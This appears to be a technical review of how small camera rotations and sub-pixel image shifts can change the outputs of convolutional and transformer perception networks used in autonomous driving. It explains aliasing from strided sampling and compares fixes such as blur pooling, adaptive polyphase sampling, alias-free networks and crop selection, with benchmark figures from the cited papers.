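# Small rotations and sub-pixel shifts as failure modes of perception in autonomous driving

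## How small rotations and shifts enter a driving camera's image

Perception is the part of an autonomous driving system that turns sensor readings into a continuously updated description of the vehicle's surroundings, including where other cars and pedestrians are and which way they are heading. Much of it consists of neural networks that take camera images as input. Engineers fit each network's parameters, often many millions of them, to example images with known answers instead of writing its rules by hand.

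A geometric perturbation rotates, shifts or scales the content of an image without otherwise altering it. People hardly notice a rotation of one degree or a shift of one pixel, but changes this small can alter a neural network's answer. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), the first report that small rotations and translations can fool a network appeared in 2015. This weakness matters for driving because a car's camera moves slightly in its mount.

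### From camera to steering wheel

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes each stage of the classic modular design. When a pedestrian steps off a kerb, a car with this design records the scene with cameras and, in many vehicles, also with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). The perception module draws a box around the pedestrian and estimates a position and a velocity. A prediction module forecasts the pedestrian's path over the next several seconds, a planning module computes a trajectory for the car, and a control layer turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the box is in the wrong place, every later module uses the wrong position.

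Much of the industry has since moved to end-to-end models, which developers train as a whole, from sensor input to driving command. Nebot and Berrio Perez treat version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as the turning point. These models start from the camera's pixels and often still have intermediate steps. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes systems that keep learned internal structure and tie it to the final driving behaviour.

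Most research on multi-camera perception uses one dataset, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). It contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with images from six cameras that together cover the full circle around the car. In bird's-eye-view (BEV) detection, a detector merges the six images into one map seen from above.

### Rotation, translation and the values in between

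Put the origin at the centre of the image and take a pixel at position (u, v). Engstrom and colleagues rotate the image by an angle θ and then shift it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically, which sends the pixel to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,  v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

In an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, one corner lies at (960, 540), measured from the center. A one-degree rotation with no shift moves that corner to about (950.4, 556.7). A digital image has values only at whole-number positions, so software has to calculate the rotated image's values from the original ones.

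The usual method is bilinear interpolation. For each pixel of the new image, the software finds the point in the old image that its content came from and averages the four pixels around it, giving nearer pixels more weight. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from the left pixels to the right ones and a fraction b of the way from the upper pixels to the lower ones, the weights are (1 − a)(1 − b) for the upper-left pixel, a(1 − b) for the upper-right, (1 − a)b for the lower-left and ab for the lower-right.

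Suppose a row of the image has the pixel values 0, 0, 200, 0, 0, where 0 is black. Shifting it one whole pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 200, 0, which is the same values in different places. Shifting it half a pixel, by averaging neighbouring pixels, gives 0, 0, 100, 100, 0. The total brightness stays the same, but the peak has halved and the bright point is now two pixels wide. A sub-pixel shift (a translation by a fraction of a pixel) therefore changes the values as well as their positions. The network's layers then sample the image again, and where they sample too coarsely for the detail present, the resulting distortion, known as aliasing, can magnify the difference. When an experiment shifts an image artificially by half a pixel, some of the measured effect may come from the slight blur that averaging adds rather than from the movement. A real camera that turns by the same amount takes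 a new picture, without this extra averaging.

Shifting an image one pixel to the right leaves an empty column on the left. Engstrom and colleagues fill it with black. Other researchers wrap the image around, so the column pushed off the right edge reappears on the left. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, object that when a camera turns, a strip of the scene leaves the view on one side and a new strip enters on the other. They therefore move a 224 by 224 pixel crop within a 256 by 256 pixel image.

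### From degrees to pixels

The pinhole model converts angles into distances in pixels. It treats the camera as a single point through which all light passes on its way to a flat sensor. The focal length f is the distance from that point to the sensor, measured in pixel widths. A ray at an angle α to the viewing axis lands f tan α pixels from the centre of the image.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one degree of yaw (rotation about the camera's vertical axis) moves content at the centre of the image sideways by 1,000 × tan 1°, or about 17.5 pixels. One degree of pitch (rotation about the left-right axis) moves it vertically by the same amount. The one-pixel shifts that much of the literature studies take a rotation of only about 0.057 degrees. These are very small angles for a camera bracket on a car.

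How many pixels the image shifts per degree of rotation depends on the camera and on any later resizing. Caesar and colleagues list a resolution of 1600 by 900 pixels and a 70-degree field of view for the nuScenes front camera, or about 20 pixels per degree. But many networks shrink the image before they process it. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) uses an input 640 pixels wide, and at that width the same degree covers only about 8 pixels. Readers therefore need to know the resolution to judge how much physical movement a "one-pixel shift" represents.

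Yaw moves the edges of the image further than the centre, because a flat sensor stretches the view towards its edges. With the 1,000-pixel focal length and an image 1,920 pixels wide, one degree of yaw moves content at the left and right edges by 33 or 34 pixels, compared with about 17.5 at the centre. A test that slides the whole image by 17.5 pixels therefore approximates this yaw well in the middle but rather badly at the sides.

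Roll, which is rotation about the viewing axis, leaves the centre of the image fixed and moves every other point in proportion to its distance from the centre. The corner of a 1920 by 1080 image is about 1,101 pixels from the centre, so one degree of roll moves it about 19 pixels, while a point 100 pixels from the centre moves less than 2. A car far ahead on a straight road barely moves because it is near the centre of the image.

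Rotating the camera displaces near and far objects alike in the image, so distance matters only when the camera changes position. With the same focal length, sliding the camera one centimetre sideways moves an object ten metres away by one pixel and an object fifty metres away by a fifth of a pixel.

### A shifted image, a moved camera, a wrong calibration

A 3D detector needs more than pixels. It also needs the camera's intrinsic parameters, chiefly the focal length and the image centre, and its extrinsic calibration, which is the stored position and orientation of the camera relative to the vehicle. Hashimoto and colleagues write the step from a pixel to a point in space as

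p = R(K⁻¹[u, v, 1]ᵀ · D) + d.

The inverse of the intrinsic matrix K converts a pixel's position into a direction, the estimated depth D gives the distance along that direction, and the rotation R and offset d convert the resulting point from the camera's coordinates to the vehicle's. An error can enter through the pixel position or through R and d. Papers on "robustness to camera changes" differ in which of these they disturb, so readers need to check this before comparing their numbers.

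Some experiments shift the image and change nothing else. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) place each picture on a slightly larger black canvas and move it by at most one pixel in their main test. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scale or shift each camera's image by up to 10% of its size. A 10% horizontal shift of a nuScenes frame is 160 pixels, roughly what a camera yaw of about eight degrees would produce.

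Other experiments move the camera itself or render the view it would have if moved. In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) re-rendered scenes in the driving simulator CARLA with the camera's pitch or yaw changed by up to 20 degrees either way, in steps of 4 degrees. Even the smallest change shifts the image by about 70 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Hashimoto and colleagues tested pitch changes of −10 and +5 degrees and shifts in camera position of up to a metre, and gave the model the new camera parameters.

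The stored calibration can also be wrong while the image is unchanged. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, study BEVFormer, a detector that projects 3D reference points into each camera image and collects image features where they land. Errors in the extrinsics, the camera's stored rotation and position, make the points land in the wrong place, so the detector might collect features of the road for a spot where a car stands. Their main test uses rotation errors of up to 15 degrees per axis and position errors of up to 0.1 metres. For the camera with a 1,000-pixel focal length, a 15-degree error displaces a point at the image centre by about 268 pixels, far more than a slightly loose bracket would.

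Moving a camera changes both the image and the correct calibration values, and an experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues separated the two effects. They moved the cameras one metre along the vehicle's direction of travel and supplied the correct new extrinsics. The planned path then missed the recorded one by 6.61 metres on average, against 0.49 metres with the original cameras. When they kept the moved images but restored the old extrinsics in the step that computes 3D positions, the error fell to 0.51 metres. Nearly all the added error had therefore come from the new calibration values, which were correct but unlike anything in the training data. This experiment tested one model and one rather large movement, which is too little to generalise from. Klinghoffer and colleagues found the opposite in one of their models, which had learned to ignore its calibration input because that input never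 varied in training. They attributed that model's losses to the unfamiliar images.

Some experiments change both the calibration and the image. *BEVHeight++* (2023) adds random roll and pitch to the stored extrinsics and then warps the image to match. This approximates a moved camera with an up-to-date calibration, so it does not test a calibration error.

A common fault on the road is that the camera moves, which changes the image and makes the stored calibration out of date at the same time. According to *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026), developers typically estimate the transform between camera and lidar once, offline, and treat it as a constant, while the real sensors drift with vibration and temperature.

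### What the right answer is, and how to score it

A classifier, which gives the whole image one label, should be invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when the input moves: f(T(x)) = f(x), where T is the rotation or shift. A shifted picture of a dog, for example, should still be labeled "dog". Manfredi and Wang point out that a detector instead needs equivariance, meaning that its output moves exactly as the input does: f(T(x)) = T(f(x)). If the image shifts three pixels to the right, the box around a pedestrian should shift by the same amount.

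In 3D detection, the correct output depends on the camera's calibration. If the camera turns and the stored extrinsics are updated to match, a pedestrian's position relative to the car should not change. But if the image shifts by 17.5 pixels and the calibration stays the same, even a flawless detector will place every object about one degree to the side. Part of the lost score in such a test therefore comes from the outdated calibration, not from errors by the network.

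Researchers also choose between average-case and worst-case measures. Shifman and Weiss define consistency as the probability that a random shift from an allowed set leaves the output unchanged. Their stricter measure counts an image only if the output stays the same under every shift in the set. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one-pixel shifts give 94.5% on the first measure and 86.5% on the second. The gap can be far wider if a network fails on exactly one of ten allowed shifts for every image. Its consistency is then about 90%, but its worst-case accuracy, the share of images it handles correctly under every shift tried, is zero.

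The older approach to adversarial testing measures the size of a change differently. In a norm-bounded attack, the perturbed image x′ may differ from the original x in any way, provided that ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the ℓp norm measures the total change and ε is a small limit. For p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and a common limit is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The half-pixel shift of the bright point above changes two pixels by 100 each, which is far outside this limit even though the shift is practically invisible.

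In ordinary 2D detection, a predicted box is scored as correct if its overlap with a real object's box meets a set threshold. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over the range of recall as the detector accepts boxes of lower confidence. AP50 sets the overlap threshold at 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes and often over several overlap thresholds.

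The mAP score is itself sensitive to box position. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, shifted a detector's output boxes by one pixel, which lowered its mAP by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects. Small objects lose more because the same shift removes a larger share of their overlap. A box 100 pixels wide shifted sideways by one pixel still has an intersection over union of 98% with its target, but a box 10 pixels wide has only 82%, which fails any threshold above that.

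For 3D boxes Caesar and colleagues dropped overlap altogether, because a box around a pedestrian or a bicycle covers so little ground that a small position error leaves no overlap at all. In nuScenes a prediction matches an object of the same class if their centres lie within a set distance on the ground, and mAP averages over thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds five average errors for the matched boxes, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a person is sitting or standing):

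NDS = (1/10) [5 mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))].

MonoDIS, an early camera-only detector, had an mAP of 0.304 and errors of 0.74, 0.26, 0.55, 1.55 and 0.13. Its velocity error of 1.55 exceeds 1 and therefore scores zero. The scores for the other four errors total 2.32, giving an NDS of 0.384. Published results are usually for the validation split, which has 150 scenes and 6,019 labelled frames according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

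These thresholds are large compared with the displacements these perturbations cause. A yaw error of one degree moves a box sideways by half a metre at 29 metres, enough to fail the strictest threshold. A one-pixel shift, at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moves it five centimetres at 50 metres. If a one-pixel sideways shift noticeably lowers a detector's mAP on nuScenes, geometry alone cannot explain the drop, so the cause must lie in how the network processes the image.

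## Why a shift of one pixel or less changes a network's output

The designers of image networks long expected small shifts not to matter. Most of these networks are convolutional: each layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The sums form a new grid of numbers, the feature map. A pattern produces the same response wherever it appears, and when the pattern moves, the response moves with it. Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the 1980s was an ancestor of today's networks, wrote that a shift of the input did not affect the final layer's response at all, according to Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

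Shifting the input to a single convolution shifts its output by the same amount, provided that the shift is a whole number of pixels, the layer computes a response at every position and the image borders have no effect. None of these conditions holds for a real camera and a working network.

### What stride discards

Networks shrink their feature maps from layer to layer, mainly to save computation. A layer with stride 2 keeps every second position in each direction and discards the other three quarters of the map.

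When a kernel responds to a narrow object such as a lamp post, one row of its feature map might be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, with the 1 at position 4, counting from 0. A layer with stride 2 keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, which gives 0, 0, 1, 0. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the 1 moves to position 5 and the layer keeps 0, 0, 0, 0, so later layers no longer receive the response to the lamp post. A shift of one more pixel moves the 1 to position 6, where the layer keeps it again.

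A shift usually changes the strength of the response but does not eliminate it. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) apply the kernel (1, 0, 1) to a row containing the values 1 and 2 side by side. With a stride of 1, the result contains 1, 2, 1, 2, which shifts with the input. With a stride of 2, the layer keeps either the two 1s or the two 2s, so a one-pixel shift doubles or halves the response.

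The strides of successive layers multiply, so four layers of stride 2 together sample the image at every sixteenth pixel. The output is then guaranteed to shift exactly with the input only when the input moves by a multiple of 16 pixels. With a combined stride of s, that guarantee covers one in s² of all whole-pixel shifts. Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2, a large classifier of the time, at 60, so the guarantee covers one shift in 3,600. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) traced the loss of equivariance through the VGG network. Every layer before the first subsampling step was perfectly equivariant. After that step, equivariance held only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each later subsampling step doubled that multiple.

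### The sampling theorem and "shiftable" features

The stride limits how much detail a feature map can contain before some of it is lost. By the sampling theorem, which goes back to Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, regularly spaced samples determine a signal completely if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. At stride s, the finest pattern in the map may therefore repeat no more often than every 2s pixels, which is every four pixels at stride 2.

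Patterns too fine for the subsampled grid appear as coarser patterns, an effect called aliasing. For example, the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 repeats every two pixels, and sampling it with stride 2 gives 1, 1, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel, the result is 0, 0, 0. The stripes become a uniform area that was not in the image, and a one-pixel shift changes that area from bright to dark.

Azulay and Weiss carry the theorem over to networks with a term from earlier work on image filters. Let r(x) be a feature's response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the stride keeps. The feature is "shiftable" if

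r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

for every x, where B is a fixed interpolation function. In words, the kept responses are enough to recalculate the discarded ones. By the sampling theorem this is true exactly when r has no frequencies above the limit.

Many classifiers end with global pooling, which adds up each feature map over all its positions and passes on only the total. Azulay and Weiss prove in three lines that for a shiftable feature this total does not depend on where the object is. Sum both sides of the definition over all x:

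Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

K, the sum of the interpolation function over all positions, is the same for every i, so the total over the kept positions is a fixed fraction of the total over all positions. Shifting the image moves the full map without altering its values, so both totals stay the same, although individual samples can still change considerably.

That last point limits how useful the proof is for driving. A classifier can work from totals alone, but a detector works from the individual samples because it has to report where the pedestrian is.

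### Why blurring is not enough

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling. In the lamp-post row, a blur can replace each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, using weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A spike at position 4 becomes 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 at positions 3 to 5, and stride 2 keeps 0, 0, 1/2, 0. A spike at position 5 spreads over positions 4 to 6, and stride 2 keeps 0, 0, 1/4, 1/4.

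The object no longer disappears, and both rows add up to 1/2 because the middle weight equals the sum of the outer two, but the peak is 1/2 in one row and 1/4 in the other. This difference would not matter in a purely linear network with pooling at the end. Real networks, however, apply a nonlinear function after almost every layer, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The layer adds a learned constant before ReLU, so the two steps together act as a threshold. With a constant of −0.3, the first row leaves 0.2 and the second leaves nothing, so the one-pixel shift still deletes the lamp post. Azulay and Weiss demonstrate the same effect with a wider blur, (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). The sampled rows are 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0, which both total 8, but a threshold at 5 removes the first row entirely and leaves the 6 in the second.

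A stronger blur does not remove this sensitivity to shifts. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) shows this with a smooth cosine wave, which needs no blurring. Suppose one full wave spans 16 pixels, and the network samples it at stride 2, sets the negative values to zero (a ReLU) and adds up the rest. By the paper's formulas, the total is 2.41. If the wave is first shifted by one pixel, the total is 2.61, or 8% more. The totals differ because cutting the wave off at zero creates sharp corners, which contain high frequencies that the coarse grid cannot represent. A second blur after the ReLU does not help, because the grid is already coarse by then. Some other nonlinear functions avoid the problem. If the network squares the values instead, for example, the two totals are equal.

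A shift of a fraction of a pixel can change a network's output even if no layer uses a stride. McGreivy and Hakim (2022), in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, imagine a sharp edge between a dark and a bright area that falls exactly between two pixels, so the camera records 0, 0, 1, 1. An edge-detecting layer doubles the difference between neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 at the edge. If the scene moves by half a pixel, the camera records 0, 0, 0.5, 1. There are now two differences of 0.5, each of which gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the layer no longer detects the edge. Any camera that averages light over the area of a pixel would produce these numbers, without any interpolation software.

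These simplified examples each use one kernel. A trained layer has hundreds of kernels with different thresholds, so losing one response will rarely determine the output. Finding out whether the small changes cancel or add up requires measurement.

### Patches and borders

Vision transformers, the other main family of image networks, sample far more coarsely at the start. They cut the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that this is the same operation as a convolution with a stride of 16. A one-pixel horizontal shift moves one column of pixels out of every patch and another in. The patches keep the same contents only if the image shifts by a multiple of 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one in 256 whole-pixel shifts.

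A vision transformer splits an image into patches and represents each one as a token. Even a shift by a whole number of patches changes the output, because the usual design adds a learned code for each patch's position in the image. A smaller shift also changes the contents of the patches, which affects attention, the step in which each token collects information from the others. Attention compares tokens in pairs and exponentiates the resulting scores to weight that information. The scores depend on the patch contents, so they change when the patches do.

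Convolutional networks can pick up information about position from the image border. When the kernel reaches past the border, most networks fill the missing pixels with zeros. The fill looks like an edge in the scene, and its effect spreads inwards with every layer, so the network's output can depend on how far an object is from the border. A turning camera adds to this border effect by bringing new content into view at one side. Chaman and Dokmanić note that these differences near the border grow from layer to layer and can spoil shift invariance even in a network without stride.

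### The one-pixel tests of 2018

Azulay and Weiss were among the first to count how often all this alters an answer. They took six ready-made classifiers and 1,000 random pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and changed each picture by one pixel in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and moved the square one pixel diagonally.
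- They shrank the photograph so that its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224 by 224 canvas, and moved it one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the canvas with colours blended from the photograph's edges.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

In the worst combinations of network and method, the top answer changed for about 30% of the images. Later papers quote this figure, which comes from shrunken photographs on an artificial background. For the classifiers VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, moving the cropped square changed 5% to 14% of answers, depending on the network and the software package that supplied it. On the black canvas, the range was 11% to 29%. These tests applied one fixed change to each image and did not search for a harmful shift.

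On the black canvas, the probability that ResNet50 gave to its first choice moved by about 9 percentage points on average, so the flips were not all between two nearly tied labels. Azulay and Weiss also trained simple classifiers on the features of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of answers when the features came from early layers, and the share grew with depth, as one would expect if the damage builds up with each round of subsampling and thresholding.

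Training on randomly shifted crops, a form of data augmentation, did not teach these networks to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the way people take photographs, with the subject in the middle and filling the frame. When they marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, they found that almost all of the pictures were close-ups of a centred face. A network can reach a perfect training score even if its output is stable only for pictures of that kind.

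One test measured how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the most typical images, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, even with the ordinary crop method. The answer also changed more often for smaller photographs, around 30% of the time for those about 100 pixels wide on the canvas, compared with around 10% for those about 220 pixels wide.

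A pedestrian at the edge of a road scene is small and off-centre, but such pedestrians are common in the scenes that driving networks train on. The explanation therefore implies that the risk is to objects that are unusual in the driving dataset, though Azulay and Weiss tested only classifiers of photographs.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's fix became the reference point for later ones. Older networks often shrank their feature maps by averaging, which blurs them, but designers switched to max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, because it gives better accuracy. Zhang saw that max-pooling first takes the maximum at every position and then discards some of the positions, so a blur can be added between the two steps.

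His example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Ordinary max-pooling with a window and stride of 2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. If the maximum is instead computed at every position and blurred before every second value is discarded, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which still differ, but by much less. The same change works for any convolution with a stride. The network computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, and blurs the result before discarding values.

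On ImageNet, Zhang measured how often a network gave the same label to two random shifts of one image. For ResNet50, the strongest of his three blurs raised this consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%, while doubling the number of layers had raised it by only 0.6 points. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though the blur removed detail. The blur helped against rotation too. In short clips that gradually turn a picture, it reduced how often the label changed between neighbouring frames from 6.8% to 5.7%. In a test with VGG on small images, the widest blur made the network only 12% slower.

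At a consistency of 91.3%, nearly one pair in eleven still gets two different labels. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's repaired networks, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of answers for shrunken photographs and up to 20% for the least typical images. The thresholds after each blur are the likely reason. When Zhang let the network learn its own blur, starting from his fixed one, consistency on small images fell from 98.4% to 97.3% while accuracy held steady. He notes that ordinary training does not explicitly reward consistency. Researchers have since tried the same blur in object detectors.

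The alternative is more augmentation. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst transformations they could find for each image, but Azulay and Weiss found that augmentation helps mainly with images made in the same way as the training images. Chaman and Dokmanić found the same limit when they trained a ResNet-18 on randomly shifted pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images. The network's consistency was 97.8% on the test pictures and dropped to 84.9% when the same pictures were turned upside down. For a version with a built-in blur, consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2%.

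The most reliable fix is to remove strides and compute every layer at every position. Azulay and Weiss built such a network for CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as the ordinary version. For larger images, this takes too much computation to be practical. Zhang estimates that computing VGG's later layers at every position would take 4 to 256 times as much computation, depending on the layer.

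### Choosing the sampling grid

Chaman and Dokmanić proposed adaptive polyphase sampling, which keeps the stride. Stride 2 on a single row can keep either the even positions or the odd ones, and a one-pixel shift swaps the two sets. Ordinary networks always keep the even set, while adaptive polyphase sampling keeps whichever set is larger, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared values. In the lamp-post example, it keeps the even positions when the spike is at position 4 and the odd ones when the spike is at position 5, so the spike survives either way. An image has four such sets, and the method again keeps the largest.

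The kept values are now identical, not just similar, so a threshold cannot make them differ. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with this change gave every image the same label under random shifts of up to 32 pixels, while the ordinary version did so 80.4% of the time. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, and processing time per image rose from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds.

The perfect score depends on cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other, and on kernels that wrap around the border in the same way. Chaman and Dokmanić repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with ordinary zero padding and randomly placed crops. Their four networks were then 92.5% to 95.2% consistent, compared with 88.9% to 91.4% for the unmodified versions, and adding a blur raised the best result to 96.3%. So more than half of the original inconsistency could remain when new content entered at the edge.

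*Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) shows that the output shifts with the input, but by an amount that also depends on which set of positions the rule selected. A network that locates objects, such as a detector, must therefore store that selection and use it to put the values back in the right places when it enlarges the map. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) includes such an enlarging step and replaces the fixed rule with one learned from data.

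Neither version helps much with a half-pixel shift. Such a shift creates new values instead of swapping two existing sets, so the rule has no identical set to pick. Shifts of a fraction of a pixel are normal for a camera on a vibrating mount.

### Alias-free networks

To handle shifts of a fraction of a pixel, a network has to treat its input as samples of a continuous image and respect the sampling theorem at every step, including the nonlinear ones. Alias-free convolutional networks, introduced in 2023, do this by interpolating extra values between the existing ones, applying the nonlinear function on this finer grid, removing the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent, and then returning to the original grid. They use polynomials instead of ReLU because squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so a grid twice as fine can represent the result. ReLU creates sharp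 corners, which contain arbitrarily high frequencies, so no grid is fine enough to represent them exactly.

Michaeli and Soudry extended the idea to vision transformers in October 2025. They started from XCiT, a transformer that compares channels instead of comparing tokens in pairs as ordinary attention does. Channels are the separate feature maps that the tokens make up together. To compare two channels, XCiT multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products over the whole image. If the image shifts, both channels shift together and the sum stays the same. The attention weights therefore stay the same too, so the mixture of channels they produce shifts exactly as the image does. This also holds for shifts of a fraction of a pixel if the signals are properly band-limited.

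A single blur strong enough for a stride of 16 would remove most fine detail, so Michaeli and Soudry formed the patches in several smaller steps, each with a milder blur. They also left out the position codes without losing accuracy. Using polynomials as the nonlinear function lowered accuracy a lot, so they kept the transformer's usual smooth one, applied it on the finer grid, and accepted a small remaining error.

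In the small version of the model, with 26 million parameters, the alias-free design raised consistency under random half-pixel shifts from 89.8% to 99.4%, while polyphase sampling reached 94.0%. A second test counted an image only if the network labelled it correctly at every shift of up to three pixels, in half-pixel steps. The ordinary model passed for 71.3% of images and the alias-free model for 81.1%, close to its accuracy of 81.8% on unshifted images.

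Training took 487 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with 69 hours for the original. Most of the extra time goes into moving between the finer and coarser grids, which also slows down the finished model. This is a serious drawback for a network that has to process several cameras many times a second.

These scores, like those for polyphase sampling, come from cyclic shifts. With crops and ordinary bilinear interpolation, the alias-free model's lead was smaller because its guarantee no longer applies, but it still beat all the other transformers in the comparison. A plain vision transformer did worst when whole-pixel shifts brought in new content. Under sub-pixel shifts of up to one pixel, the plain transformer did better than the ordinary XCiT and two other designs that borrow from convolutional networks, though it was three to four times their size.

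### Shifts that a turning camera could cause

Shifman and Weiss studied the difference between cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels pushed off one edge reappears at the opposite edge, and real shifts, in which a turning camera records new scenery. A guarantee of invariance that relies on the wrapped column does not cover real shifts. Shifman and Weiss moved a crop within a larger picture to test both networks built for invariance and very large models whose developers hoped that enough data would produce it.

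The large models were DINOv2, trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images, and OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images. Developers use both as backbones, general-purpose networks whose output feeds other networks that do the final task. Shifman and Weiss therefore checked whether a one-pixel shift changed the network's internal description of an image, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers, as well as the predicted label. They found the most similar description among 1,300 other images of the same class, and counted the description as changed if the shift led to a different match.

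The test used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stays fully visible. The table gives the percentage of images for which the result stayed the same, first under a random one-pixel shift and then under every one-pixel shift.

| Network | Accuracy | Same label, random shift | Same label, every shift | Same match, random shift | Same match, every shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
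| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |
| OpenCLIP with crop selection | 67.8 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 95.2 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 95.1 |

The paper's summary reports a significant change for "approximately 40% of the test images". This figure refers to changes in the best match in the worst case, as in the last column, not to changes of label. DINOv2's label changed under at least one one-pixel shift for 6.5% of images, and under a random one-pixel shift for 2.4%. The matching test is demanding because a tiny change in the description can swap two candidates that were almost equally similar. Still, it shows that the numbers a detector would receive from the backbone are less steady than the labels suggest.

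Larger shifts did more harm. When Shifman and Weiss allowed any shift of up to nine pixels, the label changed at least once for 16% of images with DINOv2 and for 35% with OpenCLIP. In one example, DINOv2's confidence that a picture showed a golf ball rose and fell steeply as the crop slid sideways. They attribute the regular pattern of such swings to the object's outline repeatedly crossing patches. The alias-free convolutional network, which is immune to cyclic shifts by design, was less stable under real shifts. But it was still by far the most stable of the unaided networks, so respecting the sampling theorem helps even with shifts that the proof of immunity doesn't cover.

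Their own remedy leaves the network as it is and changes what it receives. It works in four steps:

1. Consider every possible 140 by 140 crop of the 224 by 224 input.
2. Give each crop a score that depends only on the pixels inside it.
3. Pick the crop with the highest score, provided that it also beats its eight neighbours.
4. Run the network on that crop alone.

If the image moves by a pixel, the selected crop moves with it, and the network receives exactly the same pixels as before. The score only has to make the choice repeatable, even if it doesn't find the object, so a fixed pattern of random weights works almost as well as a filter that responds to blobs.

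It fails only if the winner slides out of view or a better crop enters at the edge, which allows a guarantee by counting. An image n pixels wide has m = n − k + 1 positions for a crop of width k. If the winner is equally likely to be at any of them, the probability that some shift of up to Δ pixels changes the output is at most

1 − ((m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ))².

With n = 224 and k = 140, m is 85, and a one-pixel shift does not change the output for at least 91% of images. The measured values are higher because the network often produces the same output for a different crop.

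The method lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for DINOv2 and by about five for ConvNeXt-T, a smaller network. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the shift grows, to 75% for three pixels and 42% for nine. Larger crops would preserve more accuracy but leave fewer crop positions. With 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel image, the formula guarantees only 78% at one pixel. The method covers only whole-pixel shifts, because a fractional shift changes the pixel values on which the scores depend.

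A more basic obstacle for driving is that a 140-pixel crop keeps only 39% of the image. This is acceptable for classifying one object that fills the picture, but a detector must also find objects in the other 61%.

### Newer backbones

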